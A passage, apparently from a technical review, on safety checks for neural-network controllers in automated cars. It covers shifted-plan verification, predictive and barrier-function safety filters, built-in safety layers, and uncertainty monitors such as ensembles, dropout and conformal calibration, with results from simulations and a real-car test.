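where the tolerance e(k) is 90% of the previous stage cost, with a cap of 0.01. Because the tolerance is always smaller than the stage cost, the total still falls:

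c(k+1) ≤ c(k) − ℓ(k) + 0.9ℓ(k) = c(k) − 0.1ℓ(k)

The system therefore still converges and satisfies the constraints. The performance bound is weaker, however, since the stage costs of a run can now total as much as ten times the cost of the initial plan. A constant tolerance might accept as many proposals, but the convergence proof would fail close to the target, where the tolerance would exceed the stage cost.

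Seq-AMPC also changes the training. The network produces its plan one command at a time, using the model to predict the state that each command leads to. The training loss is the MPC's own cost plus penalties for leaving the limits, for ending outside the terminal set, and for a next plan that does not improve on the shifted current plan. The loss therefore favors plans that meet the conditions the check later tests, and training does not use the expert's commands. Clement and colleagues still needed a solver to filter the 130,000 sampled starting states, keeping only those from which the MPC found a valid plan. Training took between 0.2 and 1.7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 37 hours for the earlier quadcopter network.

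The four test systems were a quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle among obstacles and a robot arm. The controller applied between 97.2% and 99.1% of the network's proposals, and its average cost was within 0.3% of the MPC's. All runs reached their targets without a violation, with 3,000 runs for each trained network. (Hoeffding's inequality turns these averages into bounds for new runs from the same distribution.)

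The results for the vehicle are the most relevant here:

| Measure for the vehicle | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful runs, network alone | 96.9% |
| Successful runs with the check | 100% |
| Proposals applied, strict cost test | 35.7% |
| Proposals applied, relaxed cost test | 98.3% |
| Average time per decision | 0.46 ms |
| Average time for the MPC | 12.2 ms |

The relaxed test matters, since the strict one discarded nearly two-thirds of the proposals. However, a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the network was useful. Every run began with an optimal MPC plan, and a controller that followed this plan and then switched to the simple controller had a cost only 0.04% higher than the MPC's. With the network, the cost was 0.02% higher. The network made a much larger difference when Clement and colleagues started both controllers from a valid but poor plan. The extra cost was then 18% without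 the network and 0.10% with it.

The vehicle model is also very simple. It is a double integrator, a point that can accelerate in any direction in the plane. It has no heading, steering angle or tyres, so, unlike a car, it can move sideways. The results show that the algorithm can handle obstacles, but they provide little evidence of how well it would steer a car.

### The assumptions in a car

All these simulations used the same equations to check the plans and to simulate the system. The 100% success rate with the check is therefore expected from the proof and gives no independent evidence about a real vehicle. Hose and colleagues leave mismatch between the model and the real system to future work.

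In a car, model mismatch affects both the check and the backup. If the model assumes dry asphalt and the road is icy, the check will approve plans that the tyres cannot carry out. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of how automated cars prepare for unexpected events, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that the guarantees of safety supervisors in general are only as reliable as their models. The backup is also weaker because it relies on an older prediction. At 30 metres per second, an uncorrected heading error of half a degree moves the car 52 centimetres sideways in two seconds. Both implementations reduce such drift by adding a fixed feedback on the measured state to the planned commands, but the proof doesn't cover the drift that remains.

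Constraint tightening can cover the mismatch between the model and the vehicle if engineers can bound it, which is difficult when tyre grip is uncertain. In the method of Nubert and colleagues, a single margin covers both the network's error and the model's error. Checking each plan online against the tightened limits would catch the network's errors directly, leaving the whole margin for the model's error.

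A parked car already has a safe starting plan, which is to stay parked. Hose and colleagues also suggest solving the MPC beforehand for a known starting state, or using the network's first plan if it passes the check. If a driver switches the system on in motorway traffic, the starting plan has to come from the network and pass the check, or from a solver with enough time to find one. The system could stay off until it has a valid plan.

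Other traffic can also make a valid backup plan unsafe, for instance when another car cuts in. The controller is then without a safe plan, as it was at the start. Zheng and colleagues point out that such an event can make a state unsafe immediately, before the controlled car has moved. Checking commands cannot prevent a collision if no possible command would avoid it.

To prevent this, the backup has to allow for what other drivers might do. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) keeps the plan clear of the reachable sets of nearby cars, meaning all the places they could get to within the planning period. The shifted-plan argument then works in traffic, assuming that after the plan ends, other drivers don't behave so irrationally or aggressively that the car's terminal set stops being safe.

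### Stopping as the safe state

For most manoeuvres in traffic, the natural terminal set is the set of states from which the car can brake to a standstill without hitting anything. Once the car has stopped, it can stay stopped indefinitely, as the proof requires. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) builds such a set by limiting the speed at the end of the plan and requiring enough room ahead to brake from that speed.

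A plan that ends in the terminal set can be much shorter than one that contains the whole stop, because a formula handles the braking. Braking from 30 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared takes 3.75 seconds and 56 metres, so a plan containing the whole stop would need 188 steps of 20 milliseconds. The steering-only controller of Vu and colleagues could not use this set on its own.

Researchers used the same induction for cars before anyone applied it to neural MPC. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), each plan has a short intended part followed by a fail-safe part that leads to a safe state. If the plan fails the check, the planner gradually moves the intended acceleration towards that of the fail-safe manoeuvre until the plan passes. If nothing passes, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre verified at the previous step.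 Adjusting the acceleration gradually is gentler than choosing immediately between the new plan and the backup.

A stopped car satisfies the proof, but it is not always safe. On a motorway, drivers behind may not expect a stationary car and may be unable to avoid it. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of how such vehicles can return to traffic after an emergency stop, describes stopping in a motorway traffic lane as usually unsafe. The hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop. In slower traffic, stopping in the lane is less dangerous because the speed difference is smaller.

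A minimal risk condition is the state an automated car should reach when it can't continue driving. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) notes that the usual version is based on the assumption that less motion means less risk. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a car that stops without analysing its surroundings may reach an acceptable state, but the manoeuvre doesn't ensure it.

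Stationary cars can also endanger people who are not on a collision course with them. A car could block an ambulance while satisfying every constraint in its controller. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). California will penalise robotaxi companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

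Engineers could choose a stricter terminal set, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. But the backup plan would then need one or two lane changes, a clear gap in each lane and a shoulder to stop on. Many ordinary driving states have no such plan, so a controller that required one would often not let the car drive. Any terminal set for traffic is therefore a compromise between how safe the final state is and how often the car can reach it.

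### Filters that adjust the command

The algorithm of Hose and colleagues accepts or rejects a whole plan. A safety filter instead looks for the smallest change that makes a proposed command safe, so it also works with networks that output only one command. A predictive safety filter does this by planning ahead. It minimises

(u(0) − π(x))²

subject to the model, the limits and the condition that x(N) lies in S. If the network's command is the start of a valid plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the nearest command that is. The shifted plan again guarantees a solution at the next step.

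The drawback is that the car has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which the network was supposed to avoid. Hose and colleagues point out that the time this takes has no worst-case bound. A filter that needs less computation simulates a few candidate commands for a short time and picks the admissible one closest to the network's. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) tested such a filter on a learned steering policy and found that it made almost no difference in normal driving. From extreme starting positions, up to 4.2 metres from the path, the filter intervened often but did not prevent every departure from the permitted corridor. From such positions, there may be no safe command for the filter to choose.

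Filters of this kind also guarantee safety without guaranteeing progress. They only try to keep the command close to the network's, and have no equivalent of the falling cost in the algorithm of Hose and colleagues. Jun and Joa (2026) showed this in simulated parking in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*. Their learned policy proposes four manoeuvres, one for each parking space, but an ordinary filter corrects only the policy's preferred manoeuvre. When a wall blocked the preferred side, the filtered car stopped safely near the wall and did not reach a parking space in any of the 50 runs.

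Jun and Joa instead have the filter look for a trajectory that is likely under all four proposals combined. When the preferred manoeuvre is blocked, the optimisation can move to another without a separate switching rule. With this filter and a two-second horizon, the simulated car reached a space in 99 of 100 runs, without collisions. Stopping was unusually easy in this test because the car could go from its top speed of 3 metres per second to zero in a single 0.1-second step. A faster car would need a terminal set to ensure it could still stop after the plan ended.

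An earlier design shows the danger of leaving out the terminal set. *A Fast Integrated Planning and Control Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2017) trained a network to imitate an MPC that plans 30 steps ahead and handles overtaking and car following. The network supplies the next five positions, and a five-step optimisation then follows them while enforcing limits on acceleration, steering and distance to other cars. In simulation, a one-tenth-scale car overtook smoothly when the network and the optimisation worked together, but with the short optimisation alone it steered and braked sharply and kept hitting the kerb.

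The network took at most 6.4 microseconds and the short optimisation at most 77 milliseconds, so the optimisation took up nearly all the computing time. Safety still depended on the network. Even with the optimisation, an early network with too little training on straight roads steered the car into the kerb, and only further training fixed this. The plan covers 0.5 seconds, but the car needs one second to stop from its top speed of 1 metre per second. A plan can therefore meet every constraint and still end with the car moving towards an obstacle it can no longer avoid. The optimisation also assumed that other cars keep a constant speed, which is least accurate when one of them brakes hard.

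### Barrier functions

A control barrier function makes it possible to filter a command without planning ahead. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. The filter permits only commands for which

h′ ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall at all, so the system stays in the safe set.

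Take a car approaching a stopped lorry. Let D be the gap, v the speed, a the acceleration and b the hardest possible braking. The car needs v²/2b to stop, so

h = D − v²/2b

is the room that would be left after an emergency stop. Since D′ = −v and v′ = a, the barrier condition becomes

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

With v = 30 metres per second, b = 8 metres per second squared and γ = 1 per second, the car may accelerate at up to 3.7 metres per second squared when the lorry is 100 metres away. At 70 metres it must brake at 4.3 metres per second squared or harder, and at 56 metres it must brake as hard as it can. With γ = 0.5, it would have to brake at 100 metres. A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

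If the network's command meets the condition, the filter passes it on. If not, the filter applies the nearest command that does. When the command enters the equations of motion linearly, finding the nearest command is a small quadratic program that a car's computer can solve quickly.

It is hard to find a valid h, one for which a permitted command always exists. The gap D alone is not valid. If the car is 5 metres from the lorry and travelling at 30 metres per second, D is positive, but with γ = 1 no acceleration satisfies the condition. Zheng and colleagues report that valid functions are hard to construct for complex driving situations with limited steering and braking. An invalid function can leave the filter with no permitted command in an emergency such as an aggressive cut-in.

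A backup barrier function avoids this by counting a state as safe only if a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as full braking in the lorry example, works from there. The method is cautious because it excludes states from which the car could swerve round the lorry but not stop in time. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which solves a differential equation for the largest possible safe set, would include them. But Zheng and colleagues consider the exact calculation intractable for car models with about five or more state variables unless engineers simplify the problem.

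### Constraints inside the network

A filter added after training may repeatedly correct the network's commands in ways that worsen its performance. Instead, the filter can be built in as the network's last layer, so that training takes the corrections into account.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, correct the command without solving an optimisation problem in operation. The barrier condition and the command limits are linear inequalities in the command. If the network's raw output violates any of them, the last layer generates candidate commands by moving the output to the borders of individual constraints and to points where several borders meet. It discards candidates that violate another constraint and outputs the remaining one nearest to the raw output. If any permitted command exists, at least one candidate is permitted. The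 network also learns how large γ should be in each state.

In a simulation of a point moving among three obstacles, this controller broke no constraint, while a plain network trained with a penalty for violations broke them in 2.67% of cases. The test took 11.3 seconds with the layer, between 13 and 15 seconds with filters that solve a quadratic problem, and 0.44 seconds with the plain network, so the guarantee removed most of the network's speed advantage. The guarantee also requires a valid barrier function, and finding one is the hardest part of the design.

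### A safety layer for tyres and stability

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control*, apply the idea to a more realistic simulated car, which weighs 1,260 kilograms and steers with all four wheels. A network imitates a nonlinear MPC and proposes ten pairs of front and rear steering angles. The safety layer corrects the pairs in order, using each corrected pair to predict the car's state for the next correction.

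The layer enforces three kinds of limits. One concerns the angle and speed of the steering. Another concerns the friction of each tyre. If p is a tyre's driving or braking force, q its sideways force, n the load on it and μ the friction coefficient, the layer requires

p² + q² ≤ (1 − ρ)(μn)²

where ρ is a reserve. A tyre that is already braking hard therefore has less grip left for steering. The remaining limit uses barrier functions to restrict the combination of yaw rate and sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it travels.

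In a first stage, the network only imitates the MPC, using 181 successful drives at 30 to 60 kilometres per hour. In a second stage, it also learns from the layer's corrections and from penalties for taking more risk than the expert. Xiong and colleagues then compared four versions in emergency lane changes at 80 to 90 kilometres per hour:

| Controller | Largest lateral error (m) | Mean lateral error (m) | Largest sideslip (degrees) |
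|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.46 | 0.12 | 8.0 |
| Network with a fixed filter | Over 3 (failed) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Network with the new layer, no joint training | 1.87 | 0.50 | 9.5 |
| Network with the new layer, joint training | 0.34 | 0.10 | 8.6 |

Adding a safety filter to the network after training made the car much worse at following its path. None of the filter's limits refers to the lane, so a car can respect all of them and still be three metres off its path. The filter probably restricted the sharp steering that the manoeuvre required. The highest yaw rate was 14 degrees per second with the filter added and 24 with the network alone, which supports this explanation.

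Joint training solved the tracking problem, but the table does not show that the result was more stable. The jointly trained version had slightly more sideslip than the network without any layer, and in a slippery turn it briefly exceeded the limit on sideslip and yaw rate. It could do so because the tyre and stability limits are soft, which ensures that the layer always finds a solution. Xiong and colleagues therefore do not claim a strict guarantee. The layer also needs estimates of the friction coefficient and the forces on each wheel, and it was tested only in CarSim, a commercial vehicle simulator.

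### A learned filter on a full-size car

In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), mainly at the Toyota Research Institute, tested a filter on a real car. Their model of the car has eight state variables, including speed, sideslip and steering angle, and accounts for the tyres' limited grip. Eight variables are too many for an exact Hamilton–Jacobi calculation, so they train a network to approximate the solution. For each state, the network estimates how close the car will come to the road edge over the next few seconds if driven as well as possible. The filter uses this estimate as its barrier function.

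Most states are clearly safe or clearly beyond recovery, and the network learns little from them. Dallas and colleagues therefore calculate trajectories that only just stay on the road and take many of the training samples from around them. In simulation, this reduced a small network's failure rate from 66% to 30% after a short training, and longer training reduced it to 8%. A learned function with an 8% failure rate still does not meet the condition of the barrier theorem, which requires a function that is valid throughout the safe set.

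In the test, a human driver tried to race around an oval course with bends of 12 metres radius, and the filter corrected the steering and the motor torque. The filter took about 3 milliseconds per command. On the straights it mostly left the driver's commands alone. Before the bends it cut the torque by more than 1,200 newton metres, and the car slowed from 13.5 to 9.7 metres per second. In one bend the driver steered too little, and the filter added enough steering to keep the car on the course. The car left the course in a simulation that used the driver's own commands. In the test itself, the car stayed within the road edges throughout.

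This test is far harder than the one with the lane-keeping car, which drove at 0.15 metres per second. On the centreline of the bend, a speed of 9.7 metres per second produces a sideways acceleration of about 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit of ordinary tyres. The test shows that a neural-network filter can run fast enough on a real car and intervene early enough to be useful.

The commands in the test came from a human rather than a neural policy. In principle this makes no difference, because the filter treats every command alike. But the closed course had no other traffic, and the filter located the road edges using a map and a high-precision satellite and inertial system that measured the car's motion 200 times a second. A car that finds the lane with a camera would give the same filter a less reliable state, so the filter would keep the car within estimated road edges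 that may be slightly wrong.

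## Measuring when the network is unsure

An uncertainty monitor runs alongside the network and computes a number that should be high when the network's output is likely to be wrong. It can sometimes give a warning when glare on the camera corrupts the estimate of the car's position. The car can then slow down, keep a wider margin or hand over control.

The uncertainty estimate depends only on the network, its input and its training data. If a lane-keeping car is perfectly centred but driving towards a stopped lorry, no uncertainty method will raise an alarm, because zero tracking error on a straight road is the most familiar input possible.

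### Noise and missing data

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing training data. If the data contain no hairpin bends, the network's command in a hairpin is partly guesswork, and adding examples of hairpins to the data would improve it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or unobserved factors, and more data of the same kind would not remove it.

The network of Vu and colleagues can have aleatoric uncertainty even though the MPC it imitates always gives the same command in the same situation. The network receives less information than the MPC, so situations that call for different commands can produce the same input. More driving data would not help the network distinguish these situations, but additional inputs would.

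To estimate this kind of uncertainty, engineers can give the network a second output. The first output μ is the command, and the second, σ², predicts the variance of the expert's command u\* around it. Training minimises the average of

(u\* − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ ln σ²

This is the Gaussian loss, the negative logarithm of a normal density without its constant term. Raising σ² shrinks the first term but increases the second. For inputs where the squared error averages s, the sum is lowest at σ² = s, so the second output learns the typical squared error without noise labels.

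Because the loss divides each squared error by σ², it penalizes steering errors in sharp bends less when the network predicts a large variance there. The variance is also a learned prediction, so it can be as wrong as the steering output in states that the data do not cover.

### Dropout and ensembles

Engineers can estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble of, say, five networks on the same data from different random starting weights, then comparing their commands. Where data are plentiful, training brings all five networks' commands close to the expert's. Elsewhere, the commands depend partly on the starting weights and tend to differ.

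Dropout achieves something similar with one network. During training, it switches off randomly chosen neurons so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout normally stops after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on in operation and evaluates the network repeatedly for the same input. Each pass switches off different neurons and therefore gives a slightly different command.

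Suppose T networks or passes produce commands μ₁, …, μ_T with mean m, and predicted noise variances σ₁², …, σ_T². The total variance is

(1/T) Σ(μₜ − m)² + (1/T) Σσₜ²

The first term, the disagreement between the commands, estimates epistemic uncertainty. The second, the average predicted noise, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The invented example below shows five steering commands, in degrees, in three situations.

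| Situation | Five commands | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bend | 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.4° |
| Same bend with glare | 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 | 0.08 | 4.00 | 2.0° |
| Unusually tight bend | −1, −1, 2, 4, 6 | 7.60 | 0.09 | 2.8° |

The mean command is 2° in every row, so the mean alone cannot distinguish the cases. A better camera would help with the glare, while more training data would help with the tight bend. With only five samples, however, the estimated variance can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

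An ensemble of small networks that imitate an MPC needs little compute. Five copies of Costa Vianna and colleagues' network would take about 29 microseconds per command. For large networks that drive from camera images, the compute needed to train and run several copies is an obstacle.

Dropout has a more basic weakness, which is easiest to see when it acts only on the last layer. Suppose the command is a sum of contributions c₁, …, cₙ from n neurons. Dropout keeps each neuron with probability k and divides the surviving contributions by k, so that the average stays the same. The variance of the command is then

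((1 − k) / k) × (c₁² + … + cₙ²)

The training data affect this variance only through the weights. The formula doesn't measure how close an input is to the data, so an unfamiliar input can have a low variance if the neurons' contributions happen to be small there.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling* (2018), Choi, Lee and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a known function of two variables, after removing all the data from one quarter of the input space. The dropout estimate of uncertainty, computed from 50 passes, hardly distinguished that quarter from the rest.

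Their alternative, a mixture density network, did so more clearly. In a single pass, it outputs several normal distributions, each with its own weight, mean and variance. The weighted spread of the means is used in place of the disagreement between passes, and the weighted average of the variances estimates the noise. The single pass took 48 milliseconds, compared with 1,209 for the 50 passes.

Choi and colleagues then let such a network steer a simulated car through recorded traffic from a US highway. When the spread of the means exceeded a hand-tuned threshold, a cautious rule-based controller took over. The network alone collided or left the road in 7.6% of runs. The combination never did, and it covered the stretch in 15.8 seconds on average, compared with 18.5 for the cautious controller alone. The published percentages fit a total of 53 runs, and 53 runs without a failure are consistent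 with a true failure rate as high as about 5% (at 95% confidence).

### Limiting the learner during data collection

DropoutDAgger uses dropout to make the DAgger loop safer. It decides at every step whether the network or the expert steers:

1. Compute the expert's command.
2. Compute a set of commands from the network, with different neurons switched off each time.
3. If a large enough share of these commands lies within a chosen distance of the expert's, apply their mean. Otherwise, apply the expert's command.
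4. In both cases, store the expert's command as the training label.

Suppose the expert's steering command is 3.0°, and the network may steer only if at least 80% of its sampled commands are within 0.5° of that. If nine of ten samples lie between 2.5° and 3.5°, the network steers. If all ten lie between 5.0° and 5.2°, the expert steers, whereas a monitor that measured only disagreement among the samples would let the network steer because they are so close together.

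Comparing the network's command with the expert's makes this rule much stronger than an ordinary uncertainty monitor, but the comparison is no longer possible once the network has replaced the MPC. The rule also doesn't guarantee safety during training, because a command can be close to the expert's and still take the car into a state the expert cannot recover from. Stricter settings reduce this risk but keep the car closer to the expert's usual path, so the data contain fewer of the unfamiliar states that DAgger is meant to collect.

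### Disagreement, unfamiliarity and danger

Disagreement between networks, distance from the training data and danger often occur together, but any of them can occur without the others. A high uncertainty score is therefore not proof that an input is new or that a situation is dangerous.

Networks can agree on an input far from the training data, as in Choi and colleagues' empty quarter. Suppose five networks learned to steer back to the line from up to 30 centimetres away. At 1 metre, all five may extrapolate alike and give the same wrong command. Such confident errors are the most serious weakness of disagreement as a warning signal.

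Networks can also disagree where data are plentiful. When there is a car in front and both sides are free, some drivers pass on the left and others on the right. In Choi and colleagues' tests, data from two such alternatives produced a high spread between the means, as missing data did. The disagreement is harmless if the controller commits to one side, but averaging the two commands may steer the vehicle straight into the car in front.

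Novel inputs can also be harmless. If a network has only driven at 0.15 metres per second, an input of 0.10 is new, but driving more slowly makes most mistakes less serious. A freshly painted building beside the road changes the camera image without affecting how the car should steer.

The opposite case is a familiar input in a dangerous situation. Examples are the stopped lorry, black ice that looks like a wet road, and every situation in which the expert makes a mistake. If the network copies the expert's bad command perfectly, there is no imitation error to detect.

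At least for networks with few inputs, distance from the data has an advantage over disagreement, because the distance to the nearest training sample puts an upper bound on the network's error under the conditions that Alsmeier and colleagues used. A monitor could compute this bound during operation and raise an alarm when it exceeds the tolerated error. The data would then not have to cover every state in advance, but sparse data would cause many false alarms. For camera images, distance in pixels means little, because a change of light can alter every pixel.

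*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well several scores identify danger. The study monitored UniAD, a large network that plans a path from camera images, and counted a plan as a collision if it would bring the car within a metre of another road user. Each result below is the probability that a randomly chosen colliding plan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 50% is no better than chance.

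| Score | Recorded driving | Closed-loop simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from dropout | 64% | 50% |
| Variance from an ensemble of five | 60% | Not tested |
| Overlap of the plan with the predicted paths of others | 79% | 80% |
| Network trained to predict collisions | 90% | 87% |

Scores that measured only the spread of the planned endpoints were poor predictors of collisions. The test is somewhat unfavourable to dropout, since it used dropout in one small part of UniAD, at a rate of 10% and with four extra passes. Using ten passes raised the first figure only to 67%. The ensemble result, which doesn't depend on these choices, supports the same conclusion.

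The trained monitor does better because it learns from examples of colliding plans. It also receives UniAD's predictions of where other road users will go, which link the plan to something the vehicle could hit. The monitor still depends on what UniAD detects. In one simulated crash, UniAD missed a bus directly ahead, and a version of the monitor without the explicit predicted paths gave no alarm. For the four planners tested, between 11% and 21% of collisions involved an object the planner had not detected.

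### What conformal calibration promises

A predicted standard deviation of 0.4° does not show how often the error will exceed 0.4°. Conformal calibration turns such a score into a range with a stated coverage, the share of cases in which the range contains the right answer. Engineers take n examples that they did not use for training and compute for each one

s = |u\* − μ| / σ

For each of n examples, the method divides the gap between the expert's command and the network's by the uncertainty estimate σ. It then sorts the results, and q is the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a new example, the expert's command lies within qσ of the network's with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 examples and α = 10%, k is 90. If q is 2.5 and σ is 0.4°, the range is ±1°.

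The guarantee requires the new example to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 examples is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is among the lowest 90 is at least 90%. This requires no assumption about the network or the distribution of the errors. A poor estimate of σ makes the ranges less useful, but the guarantee still holds.

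The guarantee applies only to average coverage over all inputs. If a tenth of the examples are sharp bends, coverage could be 18% in the bends and 98% elsewhere and still average 90%. The expert's command may also be unsafe even when the range contains it.

Driving also violates the exchangeability assumption. Inputs recorded 20 milliseconds apart are nearly identical, so the 3,000 inputs from a one-minute drive may represent only a few bends. Road and weather conditions also change after calibration. If the MPC steered during calibration, the network will later take the car into states that differ from those in the calibration data.

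Engineers can partly fix this by treating each whole drive as one example and using its largest s as the score. The network has to steer during these drives while the MPC computes commands for comparison. With 99 drives and α = 1%, q is the largest of the 99 scores. A new drive from the same distribution then has at least a 99% probability of staying within the range at every step. Regrouping the data doesn't help if the calibration drives were in summer and the new one is on snow.

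Adaptive versions of the method widen the range after each miss. This controls the share of misses in the long run, but misses may still cluster. The car also has to learn the right answer soon after each prediction. It can do this for predictions of where another car will go, but to check the steering commands, it would have to keep running the MPC.

Conformal calibration can also determine when a controller changes its behaviour. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes an earlier method, SODA-MPC, that uses a calibrated ensemble to decide when to switch to reachability-based control.

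### Slowing down and keeping a wider margin

In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (October 2025), Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues used an uncertainty score to control the speed of a real driverless racing car on a course marked by traffic cones. A network classified the camera image as straight ahead or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. When it could not separate classes, it could assign belief to a set of them, such as "easy or medium left".

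The score was the entropy of the seven class probabilities pᵢ:

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and 2.81 when all seven are equally likely. Below 2.2, the car kept its requested speed. As entropy rose, the controller reduced the speed to 90%, 80% and then 60%, and at 2.6 it cut the throttle completely. Driving at 60% of the original speed reduces the sideways acceleration in a bend to 36% of its original value, so even a moderate slowdown leaves much more grip for correcting a mistake.

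These thresholds are high. If the network gave a hard left and a hard right 50% probability each, the entropy would be only 1, and the car would continue at full speed. Even four equally likely classes give an entropy of 2. The score reflects how many classes remain plausible but not how much their steering differs.

On a normal course, the car at first mostly kept its requested speed, but later it slowed sharply and sometimes almost stopped. On a course with fallen and randomly placed cones, it slowed far more often. Manchingal and colleagues report speed traces but no rates of false or missed alarms, so the test shows that the signal can control a real car but not that it prevents accidents. The network classified 75.5% of 184 test images correctly, and some of its errors had low entropy, so the car would not have slowed down in those cases.

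Uncertainty can also affect where the car drives. Ham and Ahn (2025), in *DRO-EDL-MPC*, used it in July 2025 to widen the distance that an MPC keeps from obstacles. Their method relies on evidential learning, in which one network estimates an obstacle's position and also how well it knows the mean and variance of that estimate. Its four outputs γ, λ, α and β give

- position: γ
- aleatoric variance: β / (α − 1)
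- epistemic variance: β / (λ(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by λ, so λ acts like the number of observations behind the estimate. From these values, the method calculates a range of plausible means and the largest plausible standard deviation. In each direction, it then enlarges the obstacle by

half the range of means + 1.755 × largest standard deviation

The factor 1.755 is the average of the worst 10% of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. If the mean is known to within 0.2 metres and the largest standard deviation is 0.1 metres, the extra margin is 0.38 metres. If the mean is known only to within 1 metre and the largest standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the extra margin is 1.88 metres.

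Ham and Ahn tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network had learned to locate cars. In the unfamiliar scenario it had to locate a motorcycle, with the laser scanner mounted at a different height than in training. Each method had 100 runs in each scenario:

| Margin | Reached the goal, familiar | Reached the goal, unfamiliar | Collided, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, single position estimate | 100% | 0% | 100% |
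| Cautious, with a fixed allowance for model error | 29% | 65% | 2% |
| Evidential | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The fixed allowance avoided most collisions but often kept the car from reaching its goal. The evidential margin adapted, and the car's average closest distance to the estimated centre of the obstacle rose from 5.0 metres in the familiar scenario to 8.0 metres in the unfamiliar one. This uses uncertainty better than an alarm with a single threshold, because the car's response grows with the uncertainty.

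The evidence covers only stationary obstacles and one kind of unfamiliar input, on which the network happened to produce large uncertainties. The training does not force λ to be small for every unfamiliar object. The MPC also took about 0.2 seconds per solution, ten times the command interval of the small lane-keeping car. But the wider margins don't depend on the solver, so a faster controller that checks a network's plans could also use them.

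### Missed alarms, false alarms and warning time

A monitor has to detect failures in time without constantly stopping the car. At 50 commands a second, a false alarm on one command in 10,000 would average 18 an hour. Requiring several high readings in a row removes isolated false alarms but also delays real alarms.

The most encouraging results concern lane keeping. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) monitored networks trained by behaviour cloning to steer a simulated car from camera images. The more than 70 simulations included over 250 failures, some caused by conditions such as snow and darkness and others by faults deliberately introduced into the networks. The researchers set the alarm threshold using only normal driving. Ensembles detected most failures several seconds in advance and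 without false alarms. Ensembles and dropout both did better than a method that measures how unfamiliar the image is.

These results seem to contradict those for UniAD, but the tasks differ. In lane keeping, a wrong steering command leads fairly directly to the vehicle leaving the road, and snow or a damaged network affects many commands in a row. A collision depends on what other road users do, and the spread of the planned endpoints contains little information about that. Grewal and colleagues' results are therefore more relevant to a network that replaces a lane-keeping MPC. They are less informative about subtle errors on ordinary roads, where the input changes much less than in a snowstorm.

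For collisions, Xiong, Liu and colleagues counted alarms over continuous stretches of recorded driving. When allowed one false alarm every two minutes, their best monitor detected 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. It detected 71% to 84% when allowed one every 30 seconds. Neither false-alarm rate would be acceptable in a car. The recordings totalled only 50 minutes, too short to measure rates as low as one false alarm an hour.

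They also connected the monitor to the brakes in simulated dangerous scenarios, and the share of runs with a collision fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. It fell from 36.6% to 0.6% with stationary obstacles, but only from 85.2% to 55.6% with oncoming traffic, since braking helps less when the other car keeps approaching. All the scenarios were dangerous, so the test did not measure the downsides of unnecessary braking.

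*AutoAgent0*, from October 2026, compares several ways of supervising a driving network on 160 simulated routes, half of them with unfamiliar events. One is an uncertainty monitor that uses the scores the network assigns to its 32 best candidate paths. Its reading is high when many candidates score similarly and the best is barely ahead of the second. After three high readings in a row, the monitor requests braking, then a full stop if the uncertainty persists. The car follows the request only if the resulting path passes a rule-based check and scores better than the original.

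Adding this monitor lowered the share of successful routes from 63.8% to 46.3%. On routes with unfamiliar events, where a monitor should be most useful, success fell from 52.5% to 32.5%. A score that combines progress with penalties for collisions and other violations hardly changed, at 67.6 compared with 66.7. Excessive caution probably explains part of the drop in success, because a car that stops for good counts as a failure. Other supervisors that mainly brake also reduced the success rate, to 55.6% with a safe-distance rule and 48.8% with an MPC that adjusts only the speed. The result therefore partly reflects the limits of braking as the only response, and it comes from one monitor design with a single run per route.

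The monitor also missed real dangers. In one case, animals crossed the road and it gave no alarm before the collision. In another, the uncertainty rose as the car approached a pedestrian, but not for three readings in a row, and the car hit the pedestrian. The full *AutoAgent0* system, which checks each path against detected objects and looks for a way round obstacles, avoided both collisions and completed 83.8% of the routes.

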